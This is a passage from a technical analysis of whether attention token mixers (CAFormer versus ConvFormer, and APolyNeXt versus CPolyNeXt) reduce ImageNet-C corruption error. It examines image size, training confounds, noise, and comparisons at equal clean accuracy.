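| | B36 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 3.2 | 35.8 | 30.8 | 5.0 |
| | Mean | 40.5 | 37.6 | 2.9 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 4.6 |

With ImageNet-1K training only and 224-pixel images, the mCE falls from 51.7 for ConvFormer-S18 to 47.4 for CAFormer-S18. That corresponds to a drop from about 41 mistakes per hundred corrupted images to about 37.

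The gap has no clear trend with model size. It is smallest for S36 at 224 pixels. After ImageNet-1K training, it is 1.5 points larger for M36, whose architecture differs from that of S36 only in layer width. With one run per network, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K narrows the gap between CAFormer and ConvFormer in mCE points for seven of the eight matching pairs. But it also lowers the error of both networks, and the gap hardly changes as a percentage of ConvFormer's mCE. At 224 pixels, using attention in the last two stages lowers mCE on average by 7.4% without the extra data and 7.3% with it. At 384 pixels, the reductions are 11.2% and 11.6%.

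The two M36 models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K have the most closely matched training settings, and their corruption errors differ by 3.2 points at 224 pixels and 5.1 at 384. These gaps are as large as those of any other pre-trained pair, so mismatched regularisation is unlikely to have caused most of the difference. This comparison can't rule out an effect of the optimiser, which differs in every pair.

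The swap improves some kinds of robustness more than others. Yu and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. For the four pairs trained on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels, CAFormer's accuracy on ImageNet-A is 7.7 to 8.4 points higher than ConvFormer's. On ImageNet-R, the S18 networks tie at 48.7%, the S36 and M36 pairs differ by less than a point, and CAFormer-B36 leads by 2.8 points. The effect is steadier on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-R, but a result on one of these tests doesn't reliably predict results on the others.

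### The gap widens at 384 pixels

Larger images improve accuracy on clean photographs for all 16 networks. On corrupted images, they mostly help CAFormer and hurt ConvFormer. The table below gives the change in mCE from the 224-pixel to the 384-pixel version of each network. A negative number is an improvement.

| Training data | Size | Change in ConvFormer | Change in CAFormer | Change in the gap |
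|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | S18 | −0.7 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| | S36 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +2.6 |
| | M36 | +1.9 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| | B36 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| ImageNet-21K, then 1K | S18 | −0.3 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| | S36 | +0.3 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| | M36 | +0.6 | −1.3 | +1.9 |
| | B36 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

With ImageNet-1K training, mCE falls for three of the four CAFormers and rises for three of the four ConvFormers. It rises most for ConvFormer-M36, from 46.5 to 48.4, or about 1.5 more mistakes per hundred corrupted images, even though the model's clean accuracy improves from 84.5% to 85.6%.

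Several training changes besides resolution could affect corruption error in the upper half of this table. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-1K networks at 384 pixels, they also stopped using Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. They added a running average of the network's weights and raised the rate of stochastic depth. The two M36 networks, which have the largest gap at 6.7 points, also differed slightly in regularisation during this phase, while the other three pairs each used the same regularisation for both networks.

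The networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K allow a cleaner comparison because their 224-pixel and 384-pixel versions differ only in image size. Both versions start from the same pre-trained weights and follow the same fine-tuning recipe, without Mixup or CutMix and with averaged weights. The gap still widens for all four model sizes, by 1.7 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Image size is therefore probably the main reason the gap widens. The change of recipe may explain why the ConvFormers trained on ImageNet-1K alone worsened more (0.9 points on average, against 0.35 for the pre-trained ones), although the two groups also differ in their training data.

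At 384 pixels, the ImageNet-C test may measure how well each mixer handles enlarged images as well as corruption. The standard release stores its images at 224 by 224 pixels, and Yu and colleagues don't mention making a larger version, so their 384-pixel networks presumably received enlarged copies. Enlargement adds no detail and stretches noise and compression artefacts by a factor of 1.7, whereas these networks had learned from images with real detail at 384 pixels.

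A convolution filter also covers a smaller share of the image as the image grows. In the third stage, neighbouring tokens are 16 pixels apart, so a 7 by 7 filter spans about 112 pixels, which is half the width of a 224-pixel image but 29% of a 384-pixel one. Attention covers the whole grid at both sizes, although the grid grows from 196 tokens to 576. This difference would fit the pattern in the table, but nobody has tested that explanation, for example by enlarging ConvFormer's filters along with the image.

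CAFormer needs 3% to 5% more multiplications than ConvFormer at 224 pixels and 9% to 16% more at 384. The difference grows because the computation in attention increases with the square of the number of tokens. The two networks are therefore less closely matched in computation at 384 pixels, where the gap in corruption error is largest.

Two other families in the same robustness table show a similar pattern. Swin uses attention within small windows in all four stages, and ConvNeXt uses only convolution. All three Swin networks with scores at both image sizes improve by 3.5 to 5.0 points at 384 pixels. Four of the six ConvNeXts get worse, including the two largest in each training group. Both families were trained with AdamW, so the different response to larger images doesn't seem to depend on CAFormer's use of LAMB.

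Swin is also a good reason not to generalise from CAFormer to all attention networks. With ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels, Swin-B has an mCE of 54.4, which is 7.6 points worse than ConvNeXt-B. After ImageNet-21K pre-training the two are level (42.0 and 41.9), and at 384 pixels Swin-B is 5.3 points better. These comparisons are between whole architectures, so they are weak evidence about the mixer alone. They do show that an attention network can have a much higher corruption error than a convolution network of the same size, and that the order can reverse with the training data and the image size.

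### How certain are the gaps?

Yu and colleagues report one mCE per network, without error bars or errors for individual corruptions.

Having 16 pairs partly makes up for this, but they are not all independent. The 384-pixel networks trained on ImageNet-1K start from the 224-pixel ones, and each pre-trained network appears twice, once for each image size. That leaves eight pairs that Yu and colleagues trained separately from scratch. If the two mixers were equally good and each result were due to chance, CAFormer would win all eight about once in 256 attempts. Treating all 16 as independent would give once in 65,536, which greatly overstates the evidence.

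The spread of the gaps also gives a rough estimate of the noise. At 224 pixels, the eight gaps average 3.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Some of that spread must come from real differences between model sizes and training sets, so random variation in training probably changes a typical gap by less than 0.7 points. Noise that small is very unlikely to explain the average gap, but it could explain why the gap is 2.4 points for S36 and 4.3 for S18. Training with more seeds would make the estimate more precise, but it would not remove a bias that affects every pair in the same direction, as the choice of optimiser might.

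Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating the comparison in the 2026 PolyNeXt study. They retrained ConvFormer-S18 and CAFormer-S18 in their own code and came within 0.1 points of the published clean accuracies, but they report no mCE for the retrained networks. Their robustness table lists exactly the same values as the original paper, so it is not a second measurement of the gap.

Errors by type of corruption would show whether attention helps with every type or mainly with some, such as noise. They would be easy to measure, because the trained weights are public and the test requires no training. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) has the closest published figures. It tested 43 pretrained classifiers, including ConvFormer-B36 and CAFormer-B36, on five kinds of image damage. Its scores are the share of accuracy that remains after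 the damage, averaged over several intensities.

| Damage | ConvFormer-B36 (%) | CAFormer-B36 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 85.0 | 86.8 | 1.8 |
| High-pass filter (keeps fine detail) | 48.8 | 69.6 | 20.8 |
| Low-pass filter (blurs) | 64.8 | 72.1 | 7.3 |
| Noise | 89.5 | 97.7 | 8.2 |
| Phase noise | 54.1 | 55.7 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 68.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 |

CAFormer does better on all five, with the largest advantage when only the fine detail is left and almost none with contrast. These differences may not be due to attention, because the two networks are probably not a matched pair. The paper lists the CAFormer weights as pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned at 384 pixels, but gives only the architecture name for the ConvFormer weights. If the ConvFormer weights came from ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels, the published mCEs would be 46.3 for ConvFormer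 and 30.8 for CAFormer, a difference of 15.5 points. The properly matched B36 pairs differ by only 3.2 to 5.3 points, so most of the advantage in the table could then come from training data and image size.

The test is also easier than ImageNet-C, since both networks classify more than 99% of its undamaged images correctly. The networks differ most on a filter that has no counterpart among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. At most, the results are a reason to measure error by corruption type for a matched pair of networks.

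### Polynomial convolution and polynomial attention

Wang and colleagues built CPolyNeXt and APolyNeXt to show that vision networks don't need activation functions, so the comparison of mixers is a by-product. All four stages of CPolyNeXt use polynomial convolution, which multiplies the outputs of a coarse and a fine filter. APolyNeXt replaces it in the last two stages with polynomial attention, which uses a fourth power instead of the softmax's exponential.

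Wang and colleagues tested models in three sizes on ImageNet-C, all trained on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels. The three sizes have roughly as many parameters as S18, S36 and M36.

| Parameters (millions) | ConvFormer | CAFormer | Gap | CPolyNeXt | APolyNeXt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 4.3 | 47.9 | 45.0 | 2.9 |
| 39–41 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 2.4 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 1.8 |
| 56–57 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 42.9 | −0.4 |

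Attention lowers the mCE in the small and medium pairs, but by less than in the corresponding ConvFormer and CAFormer pairs. In the large pair, the convolution network's mCE is 0.4 points lower, even though its clean accuracy is also slightly lower. That difference is about 0.3 mistakes per hundred images, well within the noise estimated above, so it is reasonable to treat the two large networks as equally robust.

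Replacing convolution with attention in the last two stages lowers corruption error by 3.9 points in the M36 pair but not in the large PolyNeXt pair. If random variation between training runs is about as large in both studies, it is unlikely to account for a difference of about 4 points. The effect of the swap therefore seems to depend on the block around the mixer, at least for models of this size.

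The optimiser is also a confound in this second pair, since CPolyNeXt uses AdamW and APolyNeXt uses LAMB with half the learning rate. The attention version also has somewhat higher stochastic depth at every size and more dropout at the largest, so the large APolyNeXt may be regularised too heavily. The PolyNeXt results provide a useful second case with a different block, but they are no better controlled than the first.

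### Does convolution need attention to reach a low error?

CPolyNeXt-S, which uses no attention, has an mCE of 47.9. CAFormer-S18 has almost the same number of parameters but uses attention in 12 of its 18 blocks, and its mCE is 47.4. At the medium and large sizes, CPolyNeXt's mCE is 0.2 and 0.1 points lower than CAFormer's, which is effectively a tie. CPolyNeXt-L also matches the mCE of CAFormer-B36, which has 99 million parameters and an mCE of 42.6.

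Replacing ConvFormer with CPolyNeXt lowers the mCE by 3.8, 2.6 and 4.0 points, from the smallest model size to the largest. Replacing ConvFormer with CAFormer lowers it by 4.3, 2.4 and 3.9 points. CPolyNeXt, a redesign without attention, lowers the error about as much as attention does in the original block.

Attention and the redesign together lower the mCE by less than the sum of their separate gains. For the small networks, the separate gains sum to 8.1 points, but APolyNeXt-S, which has both changes, is 6.7 points better than ConvFormer-S18. For the large networks, either change alone lowers the mCE from 46.5 to about 42.5, and both together lower it to 42.9. This would be expected if the two changes corrected many of the same mistakes.

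Alternatively, these networks may be close to a limit set by their training data. CAFormer-M36 and B36, CPolyNeXt-L, and APolyNeXt-B and L range from 41 to 99 million parameters, but all have an mCE between 42.5 and 42.9 after ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels. Pre-training on more data lowers CAFormer-B36's mCE to 31.8. Near such a limit, a better mixer would reduce mCE only slightly, so the lack of a gap between the two large PolyNeXt networks would be weaker evidence about attention's effect. Testing that pair after ImageNet-21K pre-training would help to decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet-1K only.

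It is also unclear which part of the redesign is responsible. Besides the mixer, CPolyNeXt changes the channel MLP to an element-by-element product of two linear layers (the star in the formula), followed by a third:

$$\mathrm{PolyMLP}(x) = W_o\big((W_a x) * (W_b x)\big)$$

CPolyNeXt is also much deeper than ConvFormer. CPolyNeXt-S has 65 blocks, each a mixer followed by a channel MLP, while ConvFormer-S18 has 18. The large networks have 96 and 36. Wang and colleagues gave each block far fewer parameters to keep the total the same. They also trained with a quarter of the batch size and averaged the weights over the last 200 epochs. None of these changes involves attention, and several don't involve the token mixer at all.

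CPolyNeXt's mixing depends on the image, as it does in attention but not in ordinary convolution. The model multiplies the outputs of its two filters, so the fine features at a position control how strongly the coarse features there pass through. Unlike attention, it cannot connect two distant tokens directly within a block. If its low corruption error does come from its mixer, that would be some evidence that dependence on the image matters more than direct connections between distant tokens.

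Wang and colleagues put their two mixers into CAFormer-S18 in place of its own, keeping its architecture, training recipe and approximate size. Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. They did not report an mCE for these hybrids, so the experiment can separate the mixer's effect from that of the rest of the design only on clean images.

The ablations on the smallest CPolyNeXt and APolyNeXt networks, with about 6 million parameters, also measure only clean accuracy. Replacing the polynomial convolution in CPolyNeXt-T with an ordinary separable convolution and an activation lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. In APolyNeXt-T, replacing the whole attention mixer with a standard one lowers it by 1.3 points, while changing only the fourth power back to a softmax lowers it by 0.1. Most of the benefit of polynomial attention on clean images therefore seems to come from the parts around the attention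 formula, such as the small convolutions on the queries, keys and values. Those convolutions may also help lower APolyNeXt's corruption error.

Attention lowers corruption error, at least in ConvFormer's block, at every size and in every training setting that Yu and colleagues tried. But a network does not seem to need attention to be as robust as CAFormer. Wang and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they describe their networks as more robust than all the MetaFormer models of comparable size, since CPolyNeXt-S is half a point behind CAFormer-S18 on ImageNet-C and APolyNeXt-L is 0.3 behind CAFormer-M36. Still, a network without attention only has to tie with CAFormer to show that attention is unnecessary.

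### Other recent comparisons of mixers

Several other papers from 2025 and 2026 test new or swapped mixers for robustness, but none of the comparisons below gives mCE for both a model with convolution and the same model retrained with attention instead.

*LSNet* (2025) introduces a convolutional mixer that gathers context from a large area and combines features over a small one. Its three networks have mCEs of 68.2, 65.7 and 59.3, from smallest to largest. The largest, LSNet-B, scores 1.3 points lower than UniRepLKNet-A, another convolutional network. LSNet-B needs only 1.3 billion operations, and all three networks are far smaller than ConvFormer-S18, which probably explains much of their higher error. The mCEs are for whole models, so they don't isolate the mixer's effect, and the experiments that vary LSNet's design measure accuracy on clean ImageNet-1K images.

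*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) mainly tests the effect of changing the mixer. It compares self-attention with linear attention, an approximation that needs less compute, and with Mamba, which passes information along a sequence of tokens through a running state. Self-attention gives the best classification results, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. The robustness table covers ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, sketches and newly collected photographs, but not ImageNet-C. The ConvFormer and CAFormer scores show that results on those datasets don't reliably carry over to ImageNet-C.

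*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses ImageNet-C images with four corruptions (contrast, JPEG compression, noise and blur) at the middle severity. It freezes one block at a time in a trained network that combines Mamba and attention blocks, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from a shuffled disturbance of the same size. This measures how much the trained network relies on each block's content. A network trained with a different mixer from the start could learn to compensate, so these losses can't be used to estimate the difference in corruption error between mixers.

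The experiment most relevant to the PolyNeXt result is in *Your Attention Matters* (2025), which put five kinds of attention into the same vision Transformer and tested them on noisy and corrupted images. Softmax attention often had high accuracy, but it lost more of it under corruption than doubly stochastic attention, in which the weights each token gives and the weights it receives both sum to one. If changing how attention normalises its weights can change robustness, the fourth power in APolyNeXt may be one reason for its smaller gap. Putting softmax back into APolyNeXt and running ImageNet-C would test this directly.

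## Is the difference only higher clean accuracy?

CAFormer's accuracy on clean, uncorrupted images is higher than ConvFormer's in all 16 pairs, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, so attention might lower corruption error only by improving accuracy in general. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy suggests that higher clean accuracy explains about half of the corruption gap at 224 pixels and about a third at 384. Some gap remains in every comparison the published scores allow, although in some it is only about one point of mCE.

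### Why a more accurate network usually has a lower mCE

Because mCE includes mistakes that a network would also make on the original photographs, a more accurate network has an advantage, which can be larger than the difference in clean accuracy. Among the ConvFormers pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and tested at 224 pixels, clean accuracy rises from 83.7% for the smallest to 87.0% for the largest, while mCE falls from 47.5 to 35.0. In plain error, the largest makes roughly 10 fewer mistakes per hundred corrupted images, about three times the reduction of 3.3 per hundred on clean images. One likely reason is that corrupted images leave more room for improvement, since the smallest network gets about 38% of them wrong but only 16% of the clean ones.

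CAFormer's clean accuracy is 0.5 points higher on average. If each point of clean accuracy goes with three points less plain corruption error, then as a first estimate this lead would account for about 1.5 points of plain error, or 2 points of mCE. That is about half of the average mCE gap of 4.1 points.

Clean and shifted accuracy are also linked in many models outside this family. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to Transformers, on pairs of test sets, one resembling the training data and the other differing from it. It plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models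 tested on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of the validation set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation.

Their theory shows how such a line could arise. Take two classes of images, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the two centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

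$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})$$

The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. In this simple setting, clean accuracy almost completely determines accuracy after the shift, whatever method produced the classifier.

The pattern is weaker for some corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a dataset of small images in ten categories, the line explained 99% of the variation for fog but only 44% for Gaussian noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations as the images, the line explained 93% of the variation. They report that every corruption follows a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so clean accuracy should be a useful but imperfect guide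 to mCE.

Corruption error varies widely among models with similar clean accuracy. In the robustness table of Yu and colleagues, FAN-B, an attention network designed for robustness, has a clean accuracy of 83.6% and an mCE of 44.4. Swin-B, which also uses attention, has a clean accuracy of 83.5%, but its mCE is 10 points higher.

### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. In its example, one classifier scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second scores higher on shifted images but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5, so ranking them by shifted accuracy alone would hide the second classifier's larger drop.

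Their solution is to ask how well an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would do. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 ImageNet models trained without any special measures for robustness. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

A typical model has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture added little robustness beyond what higher standard accuracy would predict. But their standard models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, both convolutional networks, so this finding is weak evidence about attention.

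A change with a positive $\rho$ may still not be useful, because it could lower both clean and shifted accuracy and leave the model above the curve. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure the difference in shifted accuracy with and without the change. The corruption gap between same-size networks is such a difference, and it already favours attention in every pair. The remaining question is whether CAFormer also does better than a convolution network of equal clean accuracy.

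Whether to hold clean accuracy fixed is debatable. Clean accuracy is higher partly because the mixer changed, so correcting for it also removes a real benefit of attention. The uncorrected gap is more useful for choosing between two networks of the same size. The correction helps answer the narrower question of whether attention does anything for corrupted images that a generally better convolution network would not.

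### ConvFormer and CAFormer at equal clean accuracy

Three pairs of networks have the same clean accuracy to one decimal place, along with the same training data and image size.

| Training data, image size | Clean accuracy (%) | ConvFormer | mCE | CAFormer | mCE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 224 px | 84.5 | M36 | 46.5 | S36 | 44.7 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, 384 px | 85.7 | B36 | 48.1 | S36 | 42.7 | 5.4 |
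| ImageNet-21K, 384 px | 86.9 | M36 | 39.0 | S36 | 36.8 | 2.2 |

CAFormer still has the lower mCE in all three. The gaps correspond to roughly 1.4, 4.3 and 1.7 fewer mistakes per hundred corrupted images.

ConvFormer needs a larger network than CAFormer to reach the same clean accuracy, so the models in each pair differ in size. ConvFormer-M36 has 57 million parameters and CAFormer-S36 has 39 million. ConvFormer-B36 has 100 million, about two and a half times as many as the CAFormer it matches. All of these models have 36 blocks, so the size difference comes from layer width. If width improves robustness beyond its effect on clean accuracy, these comparisons understate the effect of attention. The published scores don't separate the two effects of width, because width and clean accuracy rise together in both families.

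For the networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and tested at 224 pixels, no two clean accuracies match exactly, but interpolation can fill the gap. CAFormer-S36 has a clean accuracy of 85.8% and an mCE of 38.5. Its accuracy lies between those of ConvFormer-S36 (85.4%, mCE 41.0) and ConvFormer-M36 (86.1%, mCE 38.4). On a straight line between them, a ConvFormer with 85.8% accuracy would have an mCE of

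$$41.0 - \frac{85.8 - 85.4}{86.1 - 85.4}\,(41.0 - 38.4) \approx 39.5$$

CAFormer-S36 is therefore about 1.0 point better than a ConvFormer of equal accuracy, and 2.5 points better than the ConvFormer of its own size. The same calculation works for every CAFormer whose accuracy falls within the range of the ConvFormers in its group. The table includes the three exact matches.

| Training data, image size | CAFormer | Clean accuracy (%) | CAFormer's mCE | ConvFormer's mCE at that accuracy | Gap |
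|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 224 px | S18 | 83.6 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 1.8 |
| | S36 | 84.5 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, 384 px | S18 | 85.0 | 46.1 | 49.0 | 2.9 |
| | S36 | 85.7 | 42.7 | 48.1 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, 224 px | S18 | 84.1 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 1.2 |
| | S36 | 85.8 | 38.5 | 39.5 | 1.0 |
| | M36 | 86.6 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, 384 px | S18 | 85.4 | 43.3 | 45.5 | 2.2 |
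| | S36 | 86.9 | 36.8 | 39.0 | 2.2 |
| | M36 | 87.5 | 33.9 | 36.3 | 2.4 |

At 224 pixels the gap averages 1.4 points, while the same five CAFormers lead ConvFormers of equal size by an average of 3.0 points. At 384 pixels the corresponding averages are 3.0 and 4.7 points. A little under half of the equal-size gap remains at 224 pixels, and nearly two-thirds remains at 384.

This method leaves out the other six CAFormers because they are more accurate than any ConvFormer in their group. The reverse method compares each ConvFormer with a point of equal accuracy between two CAFormers, which brings in the larger models. CAFormer is ahead in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points at 224 pixels and 3.5 at 384. The remaining shares of the raw gap are almost the same as before.

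Because of rounding, two networks listed at 84.5% could differ by up to 0.1 points, which could correspond to 0.4 points of mCE where the ConvFormer curve is steepest. Random variation between training runs affects both clean accuracy and mCE, so it could easily change a gap of 1.0 or 1.3. The consistent direction of the gaps is more convincing than any single value, though the comparisons are not independent because they reuse many of the same networks.

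The correction for clean accuracy is least reliable for networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone and tested at 384 pixels. There, clean accuracy rises by 0.3 points from ConvFormer-S36 to ConvFormer-B36, but mCE gets worse by 0.4. The correction therefore widens the gap, from 5.0 at equal size to 5.4 at equal accuracy.

Each comparison also needs to stay within one training set and one image size. ConvFormer-S36 reaches 85.4% clean accuracy both with pre-training on ImageNet-21K at 224 pixels and with fine-tuning at 384 pixels on ImageNet-1K alone, but its mCE is 41.0 in the first case and 47.7 in the second. A single curve through all the ConvFormers would mix these cases and could make the remaining effect of attention look much larger or smaller than it is.

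Holding clean accuracy fixed might also reduce the problem of the different optimisers. Miller and colleagues varied the optimiser, regularisation and training length on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, and the models moved along the existing line. If the same held for ImageNet-C, any advantage from LAMB would appear mostly as higher clean accuracy, and the correction would remove it. But none of those experiments used ImageNet-C, so a ConvFormer trained with LAMB would still be a better test.

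### What relative mCE can and can't add

Relative mCE is meant to adjust for clean accuracy by counting only the errors that corruption adds. Yu and colleagues don't report it, and calculating it exactly requires the separate errors for all 15 corruptions, not just the averages they report, because mCE and relative mCE weight the corruptions differently. One extra point of error on brightness adds 1.8 points to the brightness term in mCE but 7.7 in relative mCE, which divides by the increase in AlexNet's error, only 13 points for brightness. For Gaussian noise, the figures are 1.1 and 2.2. Two networks with equal mCE and equal clean accuracy can therefore have different relative mCEs, depending on which corruptions cause their mistakes.

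We can still calculate a rough version by multiplying mCE by 0.79 to get plain error, subtracting the network's clean error $e$, and dividing by AlexNet's average increase in error, 35.4 points.

$$\mathrm{relative\ mCE} \approx \frac{0.79 \times \mathrm{mCE} - e}{35.4}$$

Here mCE and $e$ are in percent, and the result is a fraction. The estimate is 103.7% for ResNet-50 and 91.5% for DenseNet-121, compared with published values of 105.0% and 92.8%. It could be less accurate for newer networks, whose errors may be spread differently over the corruptions.

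This formula gives about 60% for ConvFormer-M36 and about 56% for CAFormer-S36, which has the same clean accuracy. For the four same-size pairs trained on ImageNet-1K and tested at 224 pixels, attention lowers the estimate by 4 to 8 points. Corruption therefore seems to add less error to CAFormer, and not only because CAFormer starts from a lower error.

However, this correction is weaker than a comparison at equal accuracy. Averaged over all 16 pairs, the corruption gap is about 3.3 points of plain error, and subtracting the difference in clean error leaves 2.8. The subtraction assumes that each point of clean accuracy comes with one point of accuracy on corrupted images, but in the pre-trained ConvFormer series it came with about three. Relative mCE would probably overstate how much attention helps with corruption specifically, even if the errors for each corruption were available.

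### How closely accuracy and robustness go together across 326 models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tests this more broadly, on 326 public image classifiers. It defines corruption robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy, so a model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy on ImageNet-C scores 0.50. This ratio has a rank correlation of 0.62 with clean accuracy, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. More accurate models therefore tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy, and dividing by clean accuracy doesn't remove its influence. But the correlation is far enough below 1 that models can also differ considerably in robustness for other reasons.

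Some rows behind this figure look wrong. RegNet-Y-4GF, a convolution network, has a corruption robustness of 0.02, while the next smaller and next larger members of its family have 0.55 and 0.57 with nearly the same clean accuracy. The study also includes 19 convolution networks, each trained with three newer recipes (A1, A2 and A3), and their average robustness is between 0.04 and 0.06. For a ResNet-50 trained with A1, the listed values imply about 96 mistakes per hundred corrupted images, compared with 79 for AlexNet.

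Other measurements make such a collapse hard to believe. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, a ResNet-50 trained with the DeiT recipe, which is also modern, misclassified only 51% of corrupted images. The more ordinary results in the 2025 study agree well with other papers. Its values imply a plain error of 61.2% for the standard ResNet-50, compared with 60.8% elsewhere, and 43.2% for DeiT-S, compared with 42.8%. Hesse and colleagues treat the low values as real and suggest that the newer recipes overfit to the training distribution. A fault in image preparation for certain models seems more likely, although only retesting the same weights could confirm it.

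The low rows therefore can't be used as evidence about training recipes or convolution. They probably matter less for the overall correlation, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on how far a model falls below the others. Most of these networks have middling or high clean accuracy, so wrongly placing them at the bottom for robustness would tend to weaken the correlation, and the true value may be somewhat higher than 0.62.

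Hesse and colleagues also compared 46 convolution networks with 46 Transformers of similar size. Both groups average 81% clean accuracy, so this is another comparison at equal accuracy, at least on average. The Transformers keep 69% of their accuracy on ImageNet-C and the convolution networks keep 62%. The convolution average includes a doubtful value for RegNet-Y-4GF, but replacing it with one like those of related RegNets would raise the average by only about one point. The difference of six or seven points is in the same direction as the MetaFormer result and larger than most of its gaps at equal accuracy. However, the comparison covers whole architectures with mixed training recipes, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution about it.

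### Unusual photographs, renditions and sketches

If attention made a network more robust in general, CAFormer should also lead on other kinds of unfamiliar images. Yu and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-A contains photographs in 200 categories, collected from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-R contains renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 categories.

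The table gives CAFormer's lead over ConvFormer in percentage points. The first four rows compare networks of the same size, trained on ImageNet-1K and tested at 224 pixels. The last three compare the pairs with exactly the same clean accuracy.

| Comparison | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, S18 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Same size, S36 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Same size, M36 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
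| Same size, B36 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Both 84.5% clean (ImageNet-1K, 224 px) | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both 85.7% clean (ImageNet-1K, 384 px) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Both 86.9% clean (ImageNet-21K, 384 px) | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

CAFormer's lead of about 8 points on ImageNet-A is the largest in the table, but most of it disappears at equal clean accuracy because of how the set was built. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional point of standard accuracy comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They measured standard accuracy on the same 200 categories, so the rate may not carry over exactly to all 1,000. But from ConvFormer-S18 to ConvFormer-B36, accuracy rises by 1.8 points on clean images and 14.8 on ImageNet-A, also a ratio of about 8 to 1. At that rate, CAFormer's average clean lead of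 0.6 points would account for about 5 of its 8 points on ImageNet-A.

Even the remaining 2 to 3 points may not reflect broad robustness. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassified. If ConvFormer tends to make the same mistakes as ResNet-50, this selection would put it at a disadvantage that has little to do with how unusual the images are. Comparing which images each network misclassifies would test this.

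On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, CAFormer's leads are small and depend on the setting. At 224 pixels, after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, its lead on sketches at equal size is at most 0.9 points, and CAFormer-S36 is slightly behind. Fine-tuning at 384 pixels on ImageNet-1K alone raises the lead to between 1.5 and 3.9 points. At equal clean accuracy, CAFormer is ahead on sketches in some pairs and behind in others.

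The uneven pattern is a reason to doubt that attention gives a general resistance to unfamiliar images. Such resistance would also be unusual, since Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 among models with special training or extra data. CAFormer's lead over ConvFormer on unusual photographs comes mostly with higher clean accuracy, and on sketches it sometimes has no lead. On corrupted images, however, CAFormer stays ahead in every comparison at equal clean accuracy, so ImageNet-C is the better benchmark for finding a specific effect of the mixer.

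## What happens with pooling, random mixing or no mixing?

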